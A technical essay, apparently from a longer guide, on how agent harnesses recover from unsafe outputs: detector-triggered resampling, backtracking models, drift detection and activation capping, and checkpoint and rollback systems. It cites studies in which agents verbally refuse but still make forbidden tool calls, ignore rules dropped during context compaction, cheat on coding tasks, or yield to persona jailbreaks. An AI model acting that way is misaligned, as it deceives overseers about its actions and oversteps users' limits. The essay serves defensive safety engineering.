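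A harness can also resample an agent's tool call before it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Agent-C, that does this. A developer writes rules about the order and content of calls, for example that the agent must identify a customer before opening an order. A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks each proposed call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. If the call breaks a rule, the model generates another. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to a single argument or function name, but with most commercial models it must request the whole call again. After a fixed number of failures, it records an error message for the model and does not make the call.

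Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance to the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. In one case, a customer demanded a refund to an account other than the one used to pay. Without Agent-C, the model tried to issue the refund even though its instructions forbade this, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a person.

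Sampling again is harmless here because the rejected call never ran. By contrast, if the harness repeats a call that has already reached a payment service, it may charge somebody twice.

### Models that retract their own text

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, built the detector into the model. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to produce a special reset token after starting an unsafe answer. The software shows the user only the text after that token. The discarded text stays in the model's context and can influence the new answer, so the new answer is not an independent sample.

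In the first of two training stages, the models learned from examples of an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer. This had little effect, because the models hardly ever reset afterwards (Llama reset on 0.2% of the test prompts). The second stage used pairs of answers to reward resets after unsafe openings and discourage them after safe ones. Llama then reset on 49.9% of the prompts.

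With a reset token, Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 safety test prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without the token. For Gemma, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama reset far more often than the comparison model gave unsafe answers, so many of its resets were probably false alarms. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible word. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

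Zhang and colleagues also compared this method with plain resampling, using a more random sampling setting. The ordinary Llama model gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the reset model 2.8%. Even when a classifier chose the safer of two answers from the ordinary model, the results were less safe than single answers from the reset model.

A reset is wasteful when a long answer contains one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, therefore trained models to go back only to the faulty passage. The model outputs a marker, copies out the passage, writes a replacement and continues. In their test, an attacker had written the opening of each answer, which began helpfully and then turned toxic. Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful text in 52 of 100 cases with ordinary training, 45 with reset training and 9 with BSAFE. Its scores on two mathematics benchmarks barely changed.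 The comparison favours BSAFE, however, because its training data covered this situation and the test included no other kind of attack.

A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), identified two weaknesses in BSAFE. Copying out the faulty passage takes time, and BSAFE's training data made ordinary answers worse: a judge model preferred the answers of a standard model 71.8% of the time. In the new method, the model outputs a command to delete the last *x* tokens and then continues. For training, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers, so they knew exactly what the model should delete and how the text should go on. They then let the model generate its own answers, and a second model, the critic, determined the reward:

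- +1 for a safe answer, including one that the model had successfully corrected
- −0.2 for a necessary deletion followed by an unsafe or useless continuation
- −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion
- −1 for an unsafe answer that the model did not correct

On harmful requests from a collection of user conversations, attacks succeeded 1–2% of the time against models that could use deletion commands, compared with 24–28% for standard models and 14–17% for models with only the improved training examples. In a separate test, blocking the deletion commands raised the success rate from 1% to 18%, so most of the improvement came from correcting text rather than from making fewer mistakes in the first place. With a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, attacks still succeeded in only 2–4% of cases.

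### Checking a buffer before the user sees it

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate guard model and leaves the generating model unchanged. The system holds back the most recent tokens in a buffer, for example the last 40, and shows the user only the text before them. The guard model checks the visible text and the buffer together at regular intervals. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the buffered tokens, returns the generating model to its state before them and generates again from there, up to a maximum number of attempts.

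Without intervention, 12.28% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to BeaverTails, a set of safety test questions, were harmful. Redrawing the buffer once, with no further checks, lowered this to 10.72%. Plain resampling with further checks and up to five attempts lowered it only to 10.06%, so the additional checks and attempts achieved very little.

Changing the model's input before resampling worked much better. In a variant called introspection, the model first writes a short criticism of its own answer, beginning with an apology, and this criticism fills the buffer. The rate of harmful answers fell to 4.53%. Answer quality declined slightly, with a judge preferring these answers to a reference model's 55.95% of the time, compared with 58.34% for plain resampling.

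Even with introspection, adding more retries stopped helping at about 4.5%. A larger buffer with a single retry reached about 1% but required a longer wait. This suggests many retries failed because they started too late in the answer. If the visible text already includes "Here are the steps", resampling the next 20 tokens will probably still produce the steps.

### The arithmetic of resampling

Three quantities determine what gets past the detector:

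- *p* is the probability that a draw is unsafe.
- *m* is the detector's miss rate.
- *f* is its false alarm rate.

A draw is unsafe and passes with probability *pm*. It is safe and passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). If the harness keeps drawing until something passes, the share of unsafe outputs among those it delivers is:

*unsafe share* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose *m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.02, and the agent makes only occasional slips, so *p* = 0.05. A draft is unsafe and passes with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and is safe and passes with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. If the harness refuses after a block, it delivers an unsafe reply 1.0% of the time, a safe one 93.1% of the time and nothing 5.9% of the time. If it resamples until a draft passes, the unsafe share is 0.01 / 0.941, or 1.06%, and almost every customer gets a safe reply. About a third of the blocks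 are false alarms, and resampling gets those customers a reply too.

Now suppose the wrong record is in the context, so *p* = 0.9. The probability that a draft is unsafe and passes is 0.18, and the probability that it is safe and passes is 0.098. A system that refuses after a block delivers an unsafe reply 18% of the time, while one that resamples until a draft passes does so about 65% of the time (0.18 / 0.278). The detector is as good as before, but each new draft gives it another chance to miss unsafe output.

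With a limit of *N* draws, the harness delivers an unsafe output with a probability equal to the unsafe share times 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, where *s* is the probability that a single draw passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the equivalent formula for correct answers. For the two cases in the shop, it gives:

| Maximum draws | Safe, *p* = 0.05 | Unsafe, *p* = 0.05 | Safe, *p* = 0.9 | Unsafe, *p* = 0.9 |
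|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refuse after a block) | 93.1% | 1.00% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 1.06% | 16.9% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 1.06% | 22.0% | 40.4% |
| No limit | 98.9% | 1.06% | 35.3% | 64.7% |

Resampling works well when unsafe outputs are rare, and a single retry provides nearly all of the benefit. When they are systematic, each retry adds almost two unsafe replies for every safe one.

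Agent-C can retry safely because its solver applies the written rules exactly. In the formula, this makes *m* zero for violations of those rules, so the unsafe share is zero whatever the value of *p*. The solver does not catch harmful calls that no rule forbids.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) draws a similar lesson from programming tasks, where unit tests act as the detector. Some wrong programs pass the tests, and generating more programs does not improve the tests. A weak model that can resample without limit may therefore still do worse than a strong model does in a single attempt.

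### Draws that share a fault

The calculation for *p* = 0.05 assumes every request carries the same 5% risk. In practice, unsafe outputs tend to cluster on certain requests. Suppose 5% of the shop's requests have the wrong record in the context and a *p* of 0.9, while the other 95% have a *p* of about 0.005. The average is still 5%, and refusing after a block still delivers unsafe replies 1.0% of the time. But resampling until an output passes delivers them 3.3% of the time, compared with 1.06% in the earlier calculation.

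Test results show this kind of clustering. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt from their reset version of Llama, which had an unsafe rate of 2.8% per draw. If every prompt had the same risk, about 25% of prompts would have produced at least one unsafe answer. Only 16% did, so the unsafe answers were concentrated on fewer prompts.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. The model's decision about whether to comply changed at least once for 32% of the prompts, so sampling again could change the outcome for those. The decision never changed for the other 68%, and because most responses were refusals, many of these were prompts the model refused every time.

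The same pattern appears in mathematics. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from one benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them given ten tries at each. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because it almost never solves about a third of them. Switching to another model may not help much, because the problems that were hard for Llama were mostly also hard for Gemma-7B. The two models' solve rates had a correlation of 0.80.

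### Detectors that repeat their mistakes

The 65% figure also assumes that the detector has an independent 20% chance of missing each unsafe draft. Suppose instead that its mistakes depend entirely on the request, so that it catches every unsafe draft for 80% of requests and none for the other 20%. Its average miss rate is still 20%, but with *p* = 0.9, resampling until a draft passes now delivers unsafe replies about 18% of the time, the same as refusing after a block. Extra draws don't raise the rate because the detector catches every unsafe draft for most requests, and for the rest, the first unsafe draft passes anyway.

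Repeated mistakes therefore make extra draws less dangerous than the simple formula suggests, but they also make a second opinion less useful. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight language-model judges. If each judge had independently missed half of the wrong answers, only about 14% would have. A majority vote among judges can even make accepted answers less reliable, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on science questions.

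Discarding and resampling works worst when a request makes unsafe outputs more likely and also makes the detector miss them. This is a particular risk when the same model generates the outputs and checks them. Zhang and colleagues tested their reset models with AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts. Gemma reset in only 23.5% of cases, and 60% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker instead wrote the opening of the answer, Gemma reset in 92.7% of cases.

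Llama reset in 84.5% of the AutoDAN cases, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Even if all 15.5% of attacks without a reset succeeded, at least another 21.5% must have produced an unsafe answer after a reset. The detector worked in those cases, but the attack prompt was still in the context and affected the second answer too.

### When to stop retrying

A block is evidence about the request as well as the draft. In the shop where 5% of requests have the wrong record in the context, one block raises the probability of a wrong record to 61%, and a second raises it to 98%. Replies that pass on the first draw are unsafe about 1% of the time, compared with about 20% for those that pass on the second and about 60% on the third.

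Stroebl and colleagues use the same reasoning in a model of programming tasks. With their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 42% of all tasks are hard, compared with 83% of those whose first attempt fails the tests. By the third attempt, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right.

They also measured the best number of attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. When the penalty for a wrong program that passes the tests was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all. These results come from code, and the tests never rejected a correct program, so the numbers should not be copied directly into a safety system.

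The shop's owner can make the same comparison. In the mixed example, the first retry adds about four safe replies for every unsafe one, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe reply is less than about four times as bad as a missing one. That seems unlikely if the unsafe reply leaks a customer's address, but one retry may be sensible if the reply only has the wrong tone. The second retry adds more unsafe replies than safe ones.

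A retry cap also prevents endless loops caused by false alarms. If a customer asks the shop to confirm their address and the filter flags every address, no correct reply will pass. Sampling again will only cost money or eventually produce a reply that leaves out the address.

If the last attempt also fails, the harness should refuse or escalate to a person rather than send the least bad draft. Escalation is better when somebody needs an answer and a person can find the cause. The owner should receive the blocked drafts and the context that produced them, because the context will show the wrong customer record. The cap on attempts should apply to the whole task. Otherwise, an agent that restarts the task after a refusal gets a new set of attempts.

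Users can also resample by sending the same request again. When Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from the ordinary Llama model, at least one answer was unsafe for 66% of prompts. To limit this, a provider has to count blocked attempts across a user's conversations, since a cap on each answer will not stop someone from asking ten times.

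## How is drift noticed, and can a running model be brought back?

Resampling replaces an output but keeps the context, so it does little when the context has changed how the model behaves. Such a change is called *drift*, a departure from intended behaviour that develops over a conversation or task. Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) that further training can also cause drift, but this section covers only models whose weights stay fixed. Even within this scope, researchers use the word for three different failures.

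*Persona drift* is a change in the character a model plays. Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but some conversations move a model away from that role. In a test from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user kept pressing the model Qwen 3 32B about its consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but later, when the user mentioned that their family was worried, it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

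*Safety drift* means that an agent states a safe intention and later acts against it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Six of the seven models refused in words, but four of those six used their tools anyway. The study was a pilot with older models and one run per model, and it counted any tool call as a failure, even one that only read a file.

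Newer tests confirm that a model's words and actions can diverge. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), when GPT-5.2 refused in text under prompts that encouraged tool use, it still carried out the forbidden action 79.3% of the time. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that actions diverged from words on up to 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat. Some of this isn't strictly drift, because nothing develops over time. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that make the tool call first and decline in words afterwards. A monitor that reads only the messages of the shop's agent could record a refusal while the refund goes through, so it also has to read the tool calls.

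In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call it *constraint drift* when a safety rule loses its force as agents summarise, delegate and call tools. For example, "do not delete outside auth", where auth is a folder of login code, might become "clean up irrelevant files" in a summary, or an agent with permission only to inspect a configuration might pass on a task that involves editing it.

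Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded multi-agent tasks that involved private information. The final output leaked private information in 27.2% of the tasks, and the agents' internal messages or shared memory exposed it in 68.8%. A filter on the final output cut output leaks to 2.9% but left internal exposure at 68.8%. Adding checks on every internal message and memory write cut internal exposure to 4.6%. The agents in a replay cannot react to the checks, so a live system might behave differently. The leak counts also don't show when, or whether, a rule stopped influencing the agents.

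### Finding the Assistant's direction

Persona drift has the most developed detector. Lu and colleagues built theirs from activations, which Anthropic's linear probe also uses. The activations at one layer (one stage of the computation) form a long list of numbers, or vector, and the researchers looked for a direction in the space of such vectors that separates the Assistant from other characters. They did this for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, in four steps:

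1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judge model removed the answers that did not take on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.
3. They had the model answer the same questions as itself and averaged those activations too.
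4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's vector. The result is the *Assistant Axis*.

A separate analysis of how the role vectors vary found a very similar direction, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The default Assistant was close to the evaluator end in all three models.

Adding a multiple of the axis to the models' activations made jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona succeed less often. Subtracting it made the models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories.

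To measure drift, Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This held for all three models tested and with each of the three models that played the user. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept a model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

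To test whether a model's position on the axis predicts harm, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further an opening turn had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it answered the harmful requests. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the square of the correlation).

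Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so an alarm that triggers when the model is far from that end should miss few cases of this kind. But it would also raise many false alarms, because being far from the Assistant doesn't always mean being harmful. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Activation capping

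Lu and colleagues also used the axis to correct the model, with a method called *activation capping*. It sets a minimum, τ, for how Assistant-like the activations can be:

*h* becomes *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation vector at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the *projection*, the position of *h* along the axis. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is zero and *h* stays the same. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of *v* to raise the projection to τ.

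This example uses vectors with two entries, though real activation vectors have thousands. Let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), τ = 5 and *h* = (2, 1). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 3 below the cap, so the formula adds 3*v*. This changes *h* to (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. The part of *h* at right angles to the axis stays the same. If *h* had been (5, 5), with a projection of 7, capping would not have changed it.

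The researchers collected projections from 912,000 answers, some from the default Assistant and some from role-play. They tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. Such jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly 26% to 35% would still succeed. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. They tested no frontier or reasoning models.

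The 25th percentile is also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so capping must alter many activations in conversations where nothing is wrong. The benchmark results suggest that these unnecessary changes do little harm, but none of the four benchmarks measures role-play, and a novelist who wants a convincing villain might well notice a difference.

Capping can be restorative or confining, depending on how the safe states, *S*, are defined. If *S* is a range of activations, capping is restorative because it detects a departure and repairs it within the same step. If *S* concerns the text that reaches the user, capping is confining because it acts before any unsafe text exists.

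I think capping, as it is used, is better described as a barrier. Lu and colleagues replayed harmful conversations with capping on from the start, and the models then gave measured answers and encouraged isolated users to seek out other people. This is evidence that capping prevents drift, but weaker evidence that it could bring back a model that has already drifted, whose earlier replies remain in the context. Even as a barrier, capping guarantees only a minimum projection, and a model can do harm above that minimum.

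### Does drift accumulate?

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's persona depends more on the latest message than on slow movement that builds up turn by turn, as the word "drift" implies. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used them to predict the model's position on the axis in its next answer. The latest message predicted that position well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous answer poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

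Each message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change from the previous position. This suggests that the model's position is largely set anew each turn by the text it has just processed. If each message instead pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should predict the change better.

A conversation can bring a model back to the Assistant persona. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and it consistently answered unethical requests. After several ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. But the conversation also affects what the user writes. If a distressed user becomes more distressed with each reply, their messages can keep the model away from the Assistant persona, and the conversation can still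 escalate.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, also found that drift levels off. At each turn they compared a model's predictions for the next token with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, using a measure called KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. They then fitted a line to the change in divergence, *D*, from one turn to the next:

*change in D* = *a* + *b* × *D*

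For Llama 3.1 70B, *a* was 15.5 and *b* was −1.05. Adding the change to *D* gives a next value of 15.5 − 0.05*D*, which barely depends on the current one, and the divergence settles around −*a*/*b*, or 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force, but random variation around a fixed level also produces a slope of −1. The result is therefore evidence against accumulation but doesn't show that anything pulls the model back. The conversations also lasted only eight turns.

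In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real agent sessions, mostly in software engineering, with up to 2,484 user turns each. They copied each session at many checkpoints, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, then deleted the copy so the question could not affect the session. Models that disclaim preferences in a fresh chat often named a favourite. The shift was present at the first checkpoint and became slightly smaller later.

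This result is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model in its Assistant role, because Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding itself, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions in between. An agent's preference for Python is not dangerous in itself, and the shift is small and hard to measure. The main judge model's ratings put it at 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ratings from five judges differed on whether it was positive or negative.

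Constraint drift accumulates when agents summarise their own work. When the context is nearly full, most harnesses have a model summarise it, discard the original and continue from the summary, a process called *compaction*. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full context, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases. In a separate test, the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds of compaction.

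*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 rules and the tenth left out 1.9. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule stays lost. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules did not cause the cheating.

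### Corrections through the context

Capping requires access to a model's activations, which the shop's owner does not have if the agent runs on a commercial model. But several simpler corrections work by changing the context, which the harness controls.

Suppose the owner says at the start of a long job, "Don't email customers until I've approved the text." Hours later, the harness compacts the context to "Updating delivery notices; next step: send them," which omits the approval requirement. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without permission. Compaction dropped that instruction, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

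Summaries lose prohibitions more often than goals. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped 6.2% of the users' feature requirements but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often work out from its files what it is building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Restarting from a summary is safe in this respect if the summary keeps the rule. In Chen's tests, agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but broke a missing one 38% of the time. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports an 87% rate of loss of control when the summary omitted the constraints, and 0% with the full context or a summary that kept them. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when acting on its own summaries and in 53% when acting on summaries by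 DeepSeek-V4.

The most reliable correction is to restate the rule word for word. Chen's harness stored the rules outside the conversation and inserted them after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule appeared only in its original place. This method works only for written rules.

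Restating a prohibition may help even without compaction. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows, while instructions to do something persist. Its main explanation is that an old prohibition competes with more and more text for the model's attention.

For other kinds of drift, the evidence for reminders is less clear. Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, which reduced divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's scores by 16% to 27%. Ding and colleagues inserted a 78-token exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of the desired format. This restored the assistant style in nearly all of the 23 models tested. But the exchange also included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences,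 which nearly supplies the answers to the test questions. In a separate test of output formats, a similar exchange that did not mention the persona worked just as well.

Clearing the context removes what caused the drift but can also remove information the agent needs. When Salle and colleagues deleted the agent's earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Compaction, which clears only part of the context, does not reset the persona. Across 169 compactions in Ding and colleagues' sessions, the average change was 0.03 points. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that an agent has little reason to look for missing information unless the harness tells it what was removed. The shop's owner could therefore start a new session with the rules copied in full, a note about what is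 missing, and access to the repository.

None of this ensures that an agent that refuses to do something won't do it anyway. Yu and colleagues propose that the harness compare each tool call with what the agent has already refused to do, and stop the agent if they conflict. On their recorded failures, such a check flagged every unsafe call before it changed anything. However, they built the check from the same code that scored the agents, so this result shows little about how well it would work on new cases. The check would also block calls without changing the agent's tendencies. In *Mind the GAP*, enforcing rules on tool calls reduced leaks in all six models, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

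### Drift from what?

Every drift detector compares behaviour with a baseline. The choice of baseline determines what the detector can mistake for drift:

| Work | Baseline | What else can look like drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The default Assistant's activations | A role the user asked for |
| Ding and colleagues | The same model after meaningless text of equal length | The effect of any real content |
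| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1's predictions in the same conversation | Lasting differences between two models |
| Chen | A written rule | A change the owner made to the rule |

Ding and colleagues tested their own baseline and found that text from unrelated real sessions shifted the model's style about as much as the session itself. They also found that agents with a "drifted" context made more accurate tool calls. This advantage nearly disappeared when the next task was different, so it probably came from knowing the relevant file paths and error messages. An operator who treated this as drift and cleared the context would have made the agent's tool calls less accurate.

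The same confusion could arise in the shop. In December, the owner asks the agent to write more playful emails and lets it refund up to £20 without approval. A detector that uses November's behaviour as its baseline would flag both changes, so the baseline has to change when the owner changes the rules. The harness should record those rule changes outside the conversation, because otherwise a mistaken summary of the conversation could be taken for a new permission.

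To check whether the agent still follows a rule, the owner can combine two of the methods above. The harness copies the running session, as Ding and colleagues did, and asks the copy to do something the rule forbids. It records any tool call the copy makes without running it, as in Chen's tests. This tests what the agent would do, which asking it about the rule might not reveal.

Restarts need a detector with a much lower false alarm rate than reminders do, because an unnecessary restart could lose hours of context, while an unnecessary reminder uses about 50 tokens.

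## How do checkpoints and rollback restore an agent's work?

Reminders and restarts change what the model reads, but they don't undo the agent's changes to the files and the database. The harness needs checkpoints to do that.

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to add discount codes to the checkout page. The agent works on a copy of the shop, so nothing it does reaches a customer. One cycle of saving and restoring might go like this:

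1. Save: after every tenth step, the harness stores the conversation, the files and the test database.
2. Act: at step 40, the agent runs a script to tidy the price list. The script drops the pence, so a £37.94 lamp now costs £37.
3. Detect: at step 65, the agent runs the shop's tests, and one fails because a basket costs less than it should.
4. Choose a restore point: the owner, the harness or the agent picks one of the six checkpoints.
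5. Restore: the harness stops the agent, so that it cannot change anything in the meantime, and puts back the saved state.
6. Resume: the agent continues from there, with a note about the script.

### Three recovery boundaries

Real systems differ most in their *recovery boundary*, the set of things a rollback restores. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and found three common boundaries: the harness's records, the files in the workspace, and the whole machine, including its memory.

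LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the harness's records. LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of nodes, each of which might call a model or a tool. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each round of nodes, with the messages and results so far and the nodes due to run next. When a run returns to a checkpoint, the later nodes run again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. An optional faster mode writes to disk only when the run ends, so a crash halfway leaves no intermediate state to return to.

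By default, CrewAI writes a checkpoint after each task finishes and skips the finished tasks when it resumes. If an automatic write fails, CrewAI logs the failure and keeps running, so a developer may discover the missing checkpoint only when trying to use it.

Neither framework restores the files. In the shop, the conversation would go back to step 30, but the price list would still be missing its pence. The agent would have no record of the script and might mistake £37 for the real price. LangGraph's checkpoints also leave out its long-term memory, which LangChain keeps in a separate store. Such checkpoints are better suited to recovering from a crash than to undoing damage by an agent.

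Coding agents more often save the *workspace*, the project folder in which the agent works. Claude Code, for example, saves a checkpoint before each user prompt that starts a new turn, according to Claude Code Docs' *Checkpointing*. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. To go back, the user opens a menu of earlier prompts and restores the code, the conversation or both.

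A rewind in Claude Code would probably not have restored the price list. If the owner asked for the discount codes in a single prompt, the only restore point is before step 1. Claude Code also starts tracking a file only when Claude changes it with the file-editing tools, and the agent ran its script from the command line. The rewind would therefore have undone the script's changes only if Claude had already edited the price list with those tools.

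Claude Code's checkpoints usually don't capture edits by *subagents*, helper agents that take on part of a task. A rewind restores files that Claude had already edited in the main conversation before a subagent changed them, but most other subagent edits stay. The owner's manual changes and those made by another session at the same time normally stay too. The documentation recommends version control, such as Git, for reverting shell and subagent changes.

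Two other coding agents save at different moments. Cline copies all the workspace files into a separate, hidden Git repository after each tool use, so the owner could return to the moment just before the script ran. Hermes saves before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, but at most once per folder in each turn. It keeps up to 20 checkpoints per project and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. Its checkpoints are off by default because most users never roll back and stored copies take up space, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*.

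Cline's checkpoints leave out running programs, installed system software and files outside the workspace, so the claim in its documentation that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero" holds only for mistakes in the workspace. If the shop's test server has already loaded the damaged price list into memory, it will keep charging £37 after the rollback until somebody restarts it.

A snapshot of the whole machine avoids this problem. E2B, a service that runs sandboxes for agents, takes one by briefly pausing a sandbox and saving its files and memory, including running programs. It does this only when the developer's code triggers it, and it restores a snapshot by starting a new sandbox from the saved state.

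Crab, a research system, observes the agent's activity from the operating system to decide how much to save. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) explains that after a restore, Crab supplies stored responses so the agent does not repeat finished actions. These systems cannot take back a payment or an email, and their checkpoints do not include the shop's live database if it runs on another machine.

### Saving only what changed

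Copying a whole machine after every step would be slow and mostly unnecessary. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that when agents fixed real software bugs, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files. The DeltaBox system therefore stores only the changes, using one technique for memory and another for files.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. The agent writes to the top layer, and all the layers below it are read-only. To save a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. When the agent edits an old file, DeltaBox copies only the small blocks that changed into the new layer. To roll back, it switches to the older stack of layers, which takes the same time however far back it goes.

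DeltaBox saves the agent's memory by making a frozen duplicate of its process. The duplicate shares memory with the original, and the operating system copies a part of that memory only when the agent changes it. A rollback stops the current process and starts a new one from the frozen duplicate.

DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to make a checkpoint, but did this while the agent was waiting for the model, so the agent lost no time. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already discarded the duplicate and had to load the process from a saved image. E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 424.7 to restore.

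Both E2B and DeltaBox stored only changes in this test, so that does not explain the whole gap between them. But E2B saves and restores an entire virtual machine, while DeltaBox swaps processes inside one that keeps running. E2B spent 61% of its restore time waiting for the agent to respond after the virtual machine resumed.

This speed matters most for agents that search by trial and error. Those in this test rolled back about 28 times per task, and saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. The shop rarely rolls back, so its owner would hardly notice a half-second delay. Fast saving is more useful there because it lets the harness save after every step.

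A checkpoint that stores only changes depends on the checkpoints before it, so deleting an old one can make later ones unusable. DeltaBox deletes a saved image only when no checkpoint still in use depends on it. Frozen duplicates also take up memory. Without any limits, Dong and colleagues saw memory use grow 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. Their remedies include skipping the full save after steps that only read files. Such steps accounted for 77% of checkpoints in a typical run.

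### Choosing the restore point

In the shop, the script ran at step 40 and the test failed at step 65. The harness saves after every tenth step, so the checkpoint from step 40 already contains the damaged prices:

| Restore to the end of | Price list | Steps undone | Good steps lost from before the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 60 | Damaged | 5 | 0 |
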